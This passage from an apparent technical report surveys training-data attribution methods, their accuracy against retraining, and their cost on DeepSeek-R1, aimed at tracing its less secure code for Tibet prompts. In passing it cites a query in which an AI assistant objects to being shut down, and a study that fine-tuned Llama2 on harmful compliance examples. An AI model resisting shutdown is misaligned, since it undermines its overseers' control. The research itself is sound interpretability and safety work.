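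Ilyas and colleagues explain that widespread causes are easier to detect when each network trains on a smaller subset of the data. Suppose a test image shows an aeroplane against a blue sky, and the training data contain many similar images. If each network trains on nearly all the data, its training set always includes plenty of them, so the datamodel gives none of them much weight even though their total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the similar images at once, and the datamodel can then distribute the effect among them. Finding a diffuse cause of insecure code would therefore require leaving large parts of the data out of each training run.

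Like TRAK, the fitting procedure sets many small values to zero, which could erase the million weak documents in the earlier example. But skipping this step gave worse predictions, even with 300,000 networks instead of 10,000. An investigator can fit fewer weights by dividing the documents into, say, fifty groups and randomly including or excluding whole groups. Fitting fifty weights might take a few hundred training runs, and the investigator wouldn't have to assume that most of the weights are zero.

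### Choosing the groups before scoring

Gradient-based methods can score whole groups too. An investigator can group documents by source, using their web addresses, or by topic, using a classifier or clusters of similar texts. They can also group them by co-occurrence, for example by separating documents that mention Tibet alongside unrest from those that mention Tibet alongside source code. Scoring a group requires only the gradient of its documents' summed loss, so the investigator doesn't have to store or compare a separate gradient for each document.

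Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue that scores for groups of examples may also be more meaningful than scores for single examples. Removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically detectable amount, so its effect may not be well defined in practice. They propose attributing any number computed from the model, such as its accuracy or fairness, directly to groups. In their tests, scoring groups was up to 10 to 50 times faster than scoring individual examples. The largest model they tested was BERT, a language model from 2018.

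More recently, Berdoz and colleagues compared the training loss of two versions of a language model, one optimised towards a generated text and the other away from it. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each training example, and it works at any granularity, from small passages to large collections. Its scores agreed strongly with the results of retraining from scratch.

Grouping also reduces the number of chance findings. With a strict correction for multiple comparisons, a score must be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to be significant among a million documents, but only about 3.3 among fifty groups. The lower threshold is valid only if the investigator chooses the groups before seeing any scores.

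The main drawback of scoring whole groups is that opposite effects within a group cancel. When Ley and colleagues formed random groups of 64 examples, even the most influential groups were about half helpful and half harmful. When they grouped examples with similar gradients, the most influential group contained only helpful examples. Choi and colleagues point out that a group total near zero can mean either that all members have weak effects or that strong effects cancel. The variance of the members' scores can distinguish the two cases, but computing it requires individual scores for at least a sample of the group.

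Groups can also be too large to isolate the cause. Ley and colleagues used influence scores to find mislabelled examples in BERT's fine-tuning data. On their measure, where chance is 0.5, scoring examples individually reached 0.667, while groups of 64 reached 0.605 and groups of 256 only 0.508. Similarly, if one website among thousands in a "news" group caused the excess flaws, the group's score could obscure it.

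An investigator can score only the groups that someone has thought to define. If the cause were news about unrest in any region, a group limited to Tibet would contain only part of the cause, but its score might still be high enough to look like a complete explanation. Groups can also overlap. An article about Tibet from a state news agency belongs to both a topic group and a source group, so adding the two groups' scores would count it twice.

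A large group may also have a high score just because of its size. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset in which simple rules had labelled texts about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence increased with the number of texts it labelled, but not with its accuracy. Each rule gave only one of the two possible labels, so removing its texts changed the balance between labels. Similarly, removing every article about Tibet would change how well the model answers questions about Tibet, whatever their content. A useful test would compare articles about Tibet that mention unrest with an equal number that don't, matched for length and source.

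## How well do the scores predict what retraining would do?

An attribution score predicts how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data. Researchers can check this directly with a *retraining test*, in which they change the training data, train again and compare the result with the prediction. These tests are practical only for small models and short fine-tuning runs, so most evidence about the scores' accuracy comes from those.

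The oldest standard is *leave-one-out retraining*. Researchers remove one training example, train on the rest and record how much the target quantity changes. After repeating this for a few dozen examples, they correlate the real changes with the predicted ones. Retraining can start from random parameters (a cold start) or from the trained model's parameters (a warm start). In the four-number example, both reach the same result because there is only one minimum. A neural network has many minima, so a cold start may reach a different one for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

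In a large dataset, one example changes so little that the measurement is mostly noise. The *linear datamodeling score* therefore removes many examples at once. *MAGIC* sets out the procedure:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the target quantity.
3. Predict the same quantity from the attribution scores of the examples left out.
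4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing. Because only the order counts, a method could overestimate every change a hundredfold and still score 1. The subsets are also random, whereas an investigator wants to know what would happen without a coherent group of documents. A random 1% of the data contains only about 1% of any widespread cause, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good prediction for removing the whole cause. Group effects add further errors when the whole cause is removed.

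### Leave-one-out tests on deep networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with warm-start retraining on image classifiers of increasing size. For a 2,600-parameter network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.95 on the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on the same digits, it was 0.24. For five networks trained on small colour photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.81.

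Training choices mattered too. On a tiny network that classified flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

The ImageNet result may reflect unreliable retraining measurements as much as inaccurate scores. Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes through the data without removing anything, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million photographs. They suggest removing groups of examples to get a reliable measurement.

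Most of these correlations cover only the training examples with the highest scores. When Basu and colleagues chose images around the 30th percentile of influence, the correlations for the small digit network fell significantly. Part of that fall is expected, because these scores are so close together that any noise can reorder them. But if a drop in code security comes from a million documents that each have a small effect, their scores are also this close together.

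### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions are accurate answers to a question other than retraining. The answer to that question is the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

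where θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped and the sum runs over all n training examples. As before, ε is the extra weight on example z, so setting it to −1/n removes z.

The first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were. Dᵢ is a *Bregman divergence*. If y is the model's new output on example i, yˢ its old output and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

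This term is the change in loss minus the change a linear approximation would predict. It is never negative, and it is zero if the output stays the same. For a language model, minimising this term amounts to training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The last term, the damping from EK-FAC, penalises moving the parameters.

The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if someone pushed it away from z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. If ε is zero, the model doesn't change, even if training stopped too early.

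Suppose that training a single parameter to fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 had stopped at 2.5, before reaching the mean of 3. Continuing without the 6 would lead to 2, a change of −0.5. Longer training on all four numbers would have added 0.5, so removing the 6 accounts for a change of −1. The PBRF without damping treats 2.5 as the minimum, and removing the 6 moves the parameter to 1.33, a change of −1.17 that is due entirely to the removal.

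Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence functions and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum.
- The proximity gap comes from the damping.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of training for longer.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing a curve with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix.

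The first three sources of error account for the difference between the PBRF and retraining, and only the last two account for the difference between influence functions and the PBRF. In most of the networks tested, the last two were at least ten times smaller than the first three. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

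| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results for each network come from removing only 20 examples, so any single retraining figure could be far off, but the difference between the columns is clear. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet.

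This reading is still in use. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates that influence functions with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian are exact for the PBRF, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a remedy for the poor performance of the original formula. The PBRF gives the mathematics a valid interpretation, but it doesn't answer every investigator's question. An investigator might ask whether DeepSeek-R1 would write equally secure code for Tibet if certain articles had never been in its training data. That question is about a cold start, and the cold-start correlations in the table are mostly around zero or negative. The PBRF is closer to what a developer would do to weaken those articles' effect on a finished model.

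### What the check of EK-FAC covered

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF rather than retraining, which they thought took too much computation and was a poor match for what influence functions estimate. On small networks for regression and image recognition, they scored 500 random training examples and averaged the correlations over ten test examples. They ran a similar test on their 810-million-parameter language model, using the losses on five completions as targets. In every test, EK-FAC matched the PBRF better than plain gradient dot products did. It also did about as well as Koh and Liang's iterative approximation, and took a small fraction of the computing time when there were several queries.

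Grosse and colleagues say they don't address the gap between the PBRF and real training. They expect influence functions to miss strongly non-linear events during training, such as when the model forms complex circuits or reorganises its internal representations. If a model learned to connect a place name with careless code through such an event, EK-FAC might not find the documents responsible.

The tests also have smaller gaps. For the language model, the researchers could only approximate the PBRF by running many optimisation steps, and they did not check the scores against it for the models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. They also did not test an average over sampled outputs, whose gradient is much noisier than that of one fixed completion.

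### Tracing harmful fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used a test with a known cause. They fine-tuned the chat model Llama2-7b on harmless examples mixed with 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model's rate of compliance with other harmful requests rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it to only 0.48%, so the 20 harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group.

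Li and colleagues then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned model and had each method rank the training examples by influence. The table shows how often, in percent, each method correctly ranked a harmful example first, for three shares of harmful data.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| Influence function, approximated in rounds | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
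| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

On a second model, Mistral-7b, the gradient-based methods reached between 10% and 21% at the lowest share of harmful data, and representation similarity 96%.

Random choice would be right 8% of the time in the last column, so 0.1% and 0.3% are too low to be noise. Something must have systematically pushed harmless examples to the top. In one case from Li and colleagues, the response was a numbered list of steps for insider trading, and the example DataInf ranked first was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper.

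The first of their three explanations is that the curvature correction has little effect. They show that if the Hessian has far fewer directions with curvature than the model has parameters, its damped inverse is close to I/λ, which multiplies every direction by the same number. The influence function then reduces to a gradient dot product. This fits their results, in which the approximation in rounds and the dot product often gave nearly the same accuracy.

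The argument is less convincing in general. The damped inverse multiplies a direction with curvature h by 1/(h + λ). This factor is close to 1/λ in flat directions. Almost all directions may be flat, but training gradients tend to lie in the ones that aren't. With h = 10 and λ = 0.1, the correct factor is about 0.1, while I/λ would give 10. Grosse and colleagues also found that EK-FAC and dot products ranked very different texts highest, so curvature can matter a great deal with a better estimator and a suitable λ.

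Their second explanation is that it's unclear when fine-tuning has converged. They recorded accuracy at successive checkpoints and found that gradient-based scores were poor and unstable, while representation similarity consistently did well. The PBRF gives influence functions a meaning for models that haven't converged, but it doesn't correct unreliable gradients.

The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless examples and 90.71 after the harmful ones. However, an influence score multiplies the parameters' movement by the gradient of the target, so two movements of equal length can have completely different scores.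 A better objection is that the target was the loss on a response, not the rate of harmful answers.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters, and they didn't test EK-FAC. They also counted every example in the harmful class as influential, whether or not removing it would change the response. With 20 similar examples, removing any one might change very little, so a low score could be correct. In other tasks, they did retrain models on the examples each method selected. Examples selected by representation similarity gave better results for emotions and grammar, while all methods did about equally well in arithmetic.

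The falling accuracy is still a concern for an investigator, because the documents behind a gap in security would probably make up far less than 8% of the training data. Representation similarity isn't an obvious replacement, since it succeeded here on harmful requests that closely resembled each other, with wording such as "Give step-by-step instructions".

### Answer format and the optimizer

The paper-recycling example fits Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients follow the form of an answer more than its content. They found this pattern throughout the training of the open model OLMo, from the earliest pretraining checkpoints to the final chat model. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format were more alike than gradients from the same benchmark with different types of format.

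They then examined the data that LESS, a selection method based on gradient similarity, chose from a pool of 270,000 fine-tuning examples. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common when the target called for it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common when the target called for them.

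These scores may still predict the effects of retraining correctly, because practice with the right format often improves test results, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But a high score doesn't show that a document taught the model the subject. The researchers ran no retraining experiments and used only English question-answering benchmarks, so nobody knows how strongly the pattern affects pretraining documents and programs.

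Scores can also be wrong because the attribution method assumes a different optimizer from the one that trained the model. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, as do more elaborate methods that calculate how a small change at one step affects all the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that developers almost always use AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter.

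They derived a version for AdamW and tested it by rerunning training with one example left out of a single step. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the scores' rank correlation with the true effects rose from 0.372 to 0.734 at one learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest.

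Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation, which becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises and as more steps separate the example from the end of training. Pretraining has very many steps, so documents seen early on should be especially hard to score this way.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between different kinds of attribution method. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination. Gradient-based scores had a negligible rank correlation with scores from text-embedding models.

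Disagreement between two methods limits how accurate both can be, though it doesn't show which is more accurate. If their scores are uncorrelated for some query, at most one set can have a correlation above 0.71 with the true effects.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods may still agree on which of two documents matters more. For each query, they fitted a simple model that used one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other method ranked higher. Gradient similarity predicted an influence function's choices well, although the two rankings had almost no correlation on average. But the fitted model can reverse the order, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite order would count as perfectly predictable. The sign of a score is essential for a flaw rate because it separates documents that cause flaws from documents that prevent them.

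### Near-exact influence

*MAGIC* avoids most of these approximations by computing the derivative of the final target with respect to each example's weight throughout training. A training run is a sequence of updates, so the chain rule gives this derivative exactly. The method goes backwards through the saved run and adds up the effect of each example's weight at every step. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that two runs differ only in their training data.

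*MAGIC* predicts the effects of retraining far better than earlier methods do. When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of a small image classifier's training data, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. *MAGIC* also predicted the size of the changes correctly, whereas EK-FAC and TRAK got even the order of magnitude wrong.

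The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. TRAK estimates an average over training runs, and EK-FAC uses only the final parameters, so neither can capture how one particular run would have gone. But the comparison is directly relevant to the dispute over Li and colleagues' results. *MAGIC* also tests attribution on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, Gemma-2B, so LoRA alone can't be what makes attribution fail. And because *MAGIC* works entirely through parameter changes, it can't be true in general that they are a poor guide to behaviour. The approximations are a more likely cause of the failure.

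*MAGIC* becomes less accurate as the share of removed data rises towards 20%, because it still uses a straight-line approximation. It also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then don't account for what the model learned before that.

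Each target quantity requires three to five training runs. The difference between two flaw rates would count as one target, because it is a single number however many programs go into it. The published tests used the loss on individual examples, and nobody has yet shown the same accuracy for a flaw rate.

### One model or many training runs

For a fixed training run, all differences between predicted and actual effects are errors of the method. Once the starting parameters and data order vary, there is also variation that no method can predict. *MAGIC* writes the expected squared error of a prediction p for a target f as

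E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f)

where E is the average over training runs. A better method can reduce the first part, but the second stays the same whatever the method.

In their framework, *distributional training-data attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat this variation as part of what must be explained. They study how the distribution of a target over repeated training runs would change if an example were missing. CrowdStrike's 250 programs per configuration all came from one trained model, so they don't show how results vary between training runs.

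Variation between runs matters most when the effect is small. Suppose that the gap between the flaw rates with and without the trigger phrase varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. (The real figure for DeepSeek-R1 is unknown.)

If removing a set of documents lowered the average gap by 1 point, comparing one model trained with them to one trained without them would give almost no evidence of the change, because the difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points. It would take about 32 training runs on each side for the expected change to equal two standard errors. If removing the documents lowered the gap by 7 points, the expected change would be 2.5 standard errors with one run on each side.

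Averaging over runs can also hide an effect. Suppose some documents make the gap 8 points in half of all runs and −8 points in the other half, and that without them the gap is always zero. The average gap is zero either way, so the documents have no influence on it, even though they cause the gap in each individual model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore also define influence on the variance, and on the overall distance between the distributions of results with and without the documents. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more.

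To estimate such effects without retraining for each example, they train several models, differentiate through each training run to predict the result of removing the example, and compare the predictions with the original results. On handwritten digits, they used this method to find examples whose removal would change the variance a lot but the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this derivative after long enough training, even if the loss has no single minimum. This justifies using influence functions on neural networks better than the original derivation does, but the experiments involved only small models.

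The two approaches suit different purposes. An investigator who wants to explain why the released DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for Tibet needs the effect of the data on that one run. If they are choosing which documents to leave out of the next model's training data, they need the effect on the distribution, because that model will come from a new run.

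## What would attribution cost on a frontier model?

*MAGIC*, the most accurate method in these tests, takes three to five training runs for each target quantity. One training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to develop R1, cost an estimated $5.6 million, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. Influence functions avoid retraining but still require comparing the query with the training data, which for a large model means trillions of tokens.

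The work has four parts:

- fitting the curvature, once per model
- computing a gradient for each sampled output in the query
- computing a gradient for each training document
- storing the training gradients, or searching them when a new query arrives

Computing the training gradients costs by far the most. Each document's gradient requires running the model forward over the text and then working backward from the loss to the parameters, as in training. Scoring every document once therefore takes about as much computation as one pass of training. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) write that the cost often exceeds $1 million for a large language model. Grosse and colleagues point out that, without further savings, the investigator would have to pay this again for every query.

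Query gradients are cheap by comparison, because even thousands of sampled programs contain far fewer tokens than the training data. The curvature is an average over the training data, so the investigator can estimate it from a sample, but it takes a lot of memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores two square tables of eigenvectors, with M² and P² entries, and one eigenvalue for each of the MP weights. Relative to the weights themselves, the extra memory is

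M/P + P/M + 1

This is 3 for a layer with as many inputs as outputs, and 5.25 for one with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by dividing each layer's curvature into smaller blocks and ignoring the links between them.

### Scoring fewer documents

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to compute gradients for only some of the documents. Grosse and colleagues first chose them by keyword, using a version of TF-IDF, a standard formula from text search that gives rarer query words more weight. A word that appears in one document in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, while one that appears in half of all documents has a weight of 0.7. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains. For each query, they computed gradients only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores.

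With keyword filtering, a query takes very little compute, but the results are biased towards documents that share words with the query. In one query from Grosse and colleagues, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. One of the most influential texts for the 52-billion-parameter model was a story about a man close to death in the desert, which shares few words with the query. A keyword filter can easily discard such a text. Grosse and colleagues also warn that when two queries lead to different documents, the difference may come from the filter and not from the model.

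They therefore also scanned unfiltered text. To decide how much to scan, they fitted power laws to the scores and calculated that, for most queries, it would take about 5 million sequences to find ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. A random sample doesn't favour text that shares words with the query, but it will probably miss any particular document.

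Several queries can share one scan, because a training gradient doesn't depend on the query. But only a handful of query gradients fit in memory at once, and loading gradients from disk takes longer than recomputing them. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients. The gradient for a layer is a table of numbers. After applying the curvature correction, they used a *rank-32* approximation, which replaces the table with a sum of 32 tables, each the product of one column and one row. For a table with 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns, this requires 295,000 numbers instead of 14.7 million. The scores barely changed, and hundreds of queries then fit in memory.

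### Saving compressed gradients

Sharing a scan helps only if all the queries are ready before it starts. To answer later queries without another scan, the investigator has to save the training gradients, which requires much stronger compression.

Choe and colleagues developed LoGra for this purpose. Like TRAK, it uses projection, but it never computes the full gradient. LoGra projects a layer's inputs and output gradients first and then multiplies them, which gives the same result as projecting the full gradient with a matrix of a special form. This discards any part of the gradient that lies outside the projection. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 numbers per saved gradient, the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 128 terabytes for an ordinary projection matrix. LoGra's throughput was up to 6,500 times that of EK-FAC on the same model and data,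 though the investigator must still make one pass over the corpus to compute the gradients.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied its method, TrackStar, to an entire pretraining collection without sampling or keyword filtering, saving 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million examples. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with large gradients don't rank at the top for every query. But this means its scores no longer predict how much a document changes the target, and adding them up doesn't give a group's influence.

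TrackStar also gives less weight to directions that are common among the queries. Without this step, the top results mostly matched the questions' template. The correction makes sense for tracing individual facts, but it could be harmful when the queries are flawed programs, because the flaw may be what they have in common.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that loading saved gradients took up 96% of LoGra's query time. LoRIF therefore replaces each projected table with the product of one column and one row, and keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature. This frees space for a larger projection, which improves the scores.

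Li and colleagues tested the method on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Preparing the gradients took 186 hours on two GPUs, compared with 180 for LoGra. The gradients took up 334 GiB instead of 1,815 (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes), and scoring 1,000 queries took under four minutes instead of 18. To check the rankings, they trained the model for one step on the 48 top-ranked examples for each query. The probability of the query's text rose about 1.5 times as much as with LoGra's top 48. This shows that the top examples were useful, but not that the scores predict what would happen if developers removed documents from pretraining.

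The same paper also measured how much compression reduces accuracy. The next table shows results for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), which the researchers could retrain on random halves of its data. The times are for 487 queries.

| Method | Storage | Time | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
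| LoRIF, medium | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, small | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

EK-FAC scored highest because it recomputes the training gradients in full, which also made it so slow. The smallest version of LoRIF scored only about a third as high.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF further by ignoring the curvature and using only the last four blocks of the network. The backward computation can then stop early, and they processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. However, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread evenly through the network on average and that the middle layers had the most abstract patterns. Using only the last four blocks may therefore miss a connection between news about a place and careless code.

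The largest published applications of attribution still fall far short of the scale of a frontier model's pretraining data. The operation counts below are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Method | Largest model | Text scored | Operations for one gradient pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (2023) | 52 billion parameters | 10 million sequences, 5.1 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
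| LoGra (2024) | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| TrackStar (2024) | 8 billion | 365 million examples, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| LoRIF (2026) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, at most 1.9 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ |

### An estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is almost two years old, but DeepSeek has published enough figures to estimate the cost of attribution on it. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters.

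Suppose that R1's pretraining data are the 14.8 trillion tokens used for V3, and that the investigator scores each token once. Running a model forward takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and the backward computation takes about four. Ignoring the extra work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, one pass takes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

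This is about 430 times as much as for TrackStar's corpus. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours to train on each trillion tokens, so a pass would take about 2.7 million GPU hours. The $5.6 million estimate implies a price of roughly $2.07 per GPU hour, so the pass would cost $5.5 million.

The calculation assumes that computing a separate gradient for each document is as efficient as training, which needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch. LoRIF's timings suggest this is realistic. Scaling its 186 hours on two GPUs by the number of tokens and active parameters gives about 1.5 million GPU hours if every example was the maximum 512 tokens long, and 3 million if the average was half that.

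Attribution would cost more on a larger frontier model. Suppose the model took 10²⁶ operations to train. One pass over its pretraining data should take no more operations than training did, which is at most about 30 times as many as the pass for DeepSeek-R1. At the same price per operation, the pass would cost at most about $170 million. A large developer could afford this once for an important question, but not for every fault that users report.

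Storage depends on how the investigator divides the data and compresses the gradients. Cutting 14.8 trillion tokens into sequences of 512 gives 29 billion sequences. At two bytes per number, one full gradient would take up 1.3 terabytes, and all of them together 39 billion terabytes. Saving only 65,536 numbers per sequence, as TrackStar did, would reduce the total to 3,800 terabytes. But the model has 84 times as many parameters as TrackStar's, so compressing its gradients to the same size would probably lose more information.

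LoRIF needs much more space for this type of model because it stores a column and a row for every weight matrix. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists 257 experts per layer, each with three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights. The 58 such layers contain almost 45,000 matrices. If the projection divides both dimensions by 256, as in LoRIF's lower-storage test on Apertus-70B, each matrix needs 28 + 8 = 36 numbers. Each sequence then needs 1.6 million numbers, or 3.2 megabytes, and the whole corpus needs 93 petabytes. Apertus-70B needed only 94 kilobytes per example because it has fewer, larger matrices.

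EK-FAC would be more manageable. For a matrix of 7,168 by 2,048, it stores 4.8 extra numbers per weight. If the same ratio held for the whole model, the curvature would take up about 13 terabytes at four bytes per number, enough to fill 90 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, so a developer could easily supply that many. But each expert processes only a small share of the tokens, so the investigator would need a larger sample to estimate each expert's curvature well.

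Scanning 10 million sequences, as in 2023, would cover only 0.035% of the corpus. It would take about 920 GPU hours and cost about $1,900.

For its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, Guide Labs retrieves similar training text instead of computing influence functions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects influence functions because inverting the Hessian would be intractable at that scale. The retrieval index covers 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens and takes up 808 gigabytes, about 73 bytes per passage. The company had already computed a representation of each passage while labelling the data, so the index required no further pass with the labelling model. EK-FAC and projection have already made the Hessian tractable, so the stronger argument for retrieval is that it needs no training gradients, though it doesn't measure influence.

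### What changes for an average over many outputs

The difference between two flaw rates depends on many programs, but the programs' weighted gradients add up to a single query, so the scan takes no more compute than a scan for one completion.

Computing the combined query takes longer, but it still requires little compute compared with processing the corpus. If the investigator samples 25,000 outputs with the trigger phrase and 25,000 without it, and each has 5,000 tokens including the model's reasoning, the total is 250 million tokens, or one for every 59,000 in the corpus. Generating the outputs takes additional compute, but the total is still comparatively small.

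An investigator with only one planned question also doesn't need to store the gradients. The computer can compare each training gradient with the query, save the score and discard the gradient. At four bytes each, the 29 billion scores would take up 116 gigabytes, compared with 93 petabytes for LoRIF's compressed gradients. Saving the gradients is worthwhile only if the investigator expects to ask more questions.

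The rank-32 approximation may work less well for an averaged query. Before the curvature correction, the rank of a layer's gradient for one completion can't exceed the number of tokens in that completion, which helps explain why the gradient compresses so well. An average over 50,000 outputs covers too many tokens for this limit to matter. Grosse and colleagues tested the approximation on single completions, so an investigator should test it again on the averaged query or keep that query in full. A full query is as large as the model, which is manageable if there are only a few.

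Keyword filtering is a poor fit because a difference between two rates contains no words to search for. Searching with words from the flawed programs would produce 10,000 candidates that mostly contain code, while searching for "Tibet" would produce candidates mostly about Tibet. The choice of search words therefore largely determines which explanation the scores can support.

Sampling fits much better, as long as the investigator chooses groups of documents first. In the earlier example of a million weak documents, the random error in each score was a hundred times the document's true effect. Averaging the scores of 250,000 of them would reduce that error to a fifth of the effect, which is small enough for the effect to be detected. If each document is one sequence long, a random sample of 10 million sequences from the whole corpus would contain only about 350 of the million, far too few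 to detect the effect.

Scoring 250,000 sequences from each of fifty groups would take about 1,150 GPU hours and cost less than $2,500. The price depends on the size of the sample and the model, not on the size of the corpus. Keywords are useful for defining the groups because the investigator also scores groups that don't contain them. Part of the budget should still go to sampling more programs, to reduce the error in the query gradient.

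### Who has the data

DeepSeek has released R1's weights but not its pretraining data, so only DeepSeek can run these scans on that data. Methods such as EK-FAC, LoGra and LoRIF need the final parameters and the training data. TracIn also needs checkpoints saved during training. Methods that trace the whole training run need still more. Deng and colleagues, for example, use a log of the batches and learning rates. TrackStar uses the optimizer's running estimates of squared gradients. If a developer didn't save such records, it may have to repeat the training run to recover them.

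A developer looking for the cause of the Tibetan gap could begin with the fine-tuning data, which are far cheaper to search. Scoring a million examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about 900 GPU hours and cost less than $2,000. Reinforcement learning is harder to examine because the training text consists of the model's own answers, and the developer needs to have kept those answers and the grader's scores.

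Outsiders who can only prompt a model can measure its flaw rate, but they can't compute gradients. If the weights are open, they can also compute the query gradient. For DeepSeek-R1, the parameters and one gradient of the same size would fill the memory of about 18 GPUs with 141 gigabytes each. Outsiders with the weights can also estimate the curvature from public web text, but a mix of text that differs from the training data would introduce an error of unknown size.

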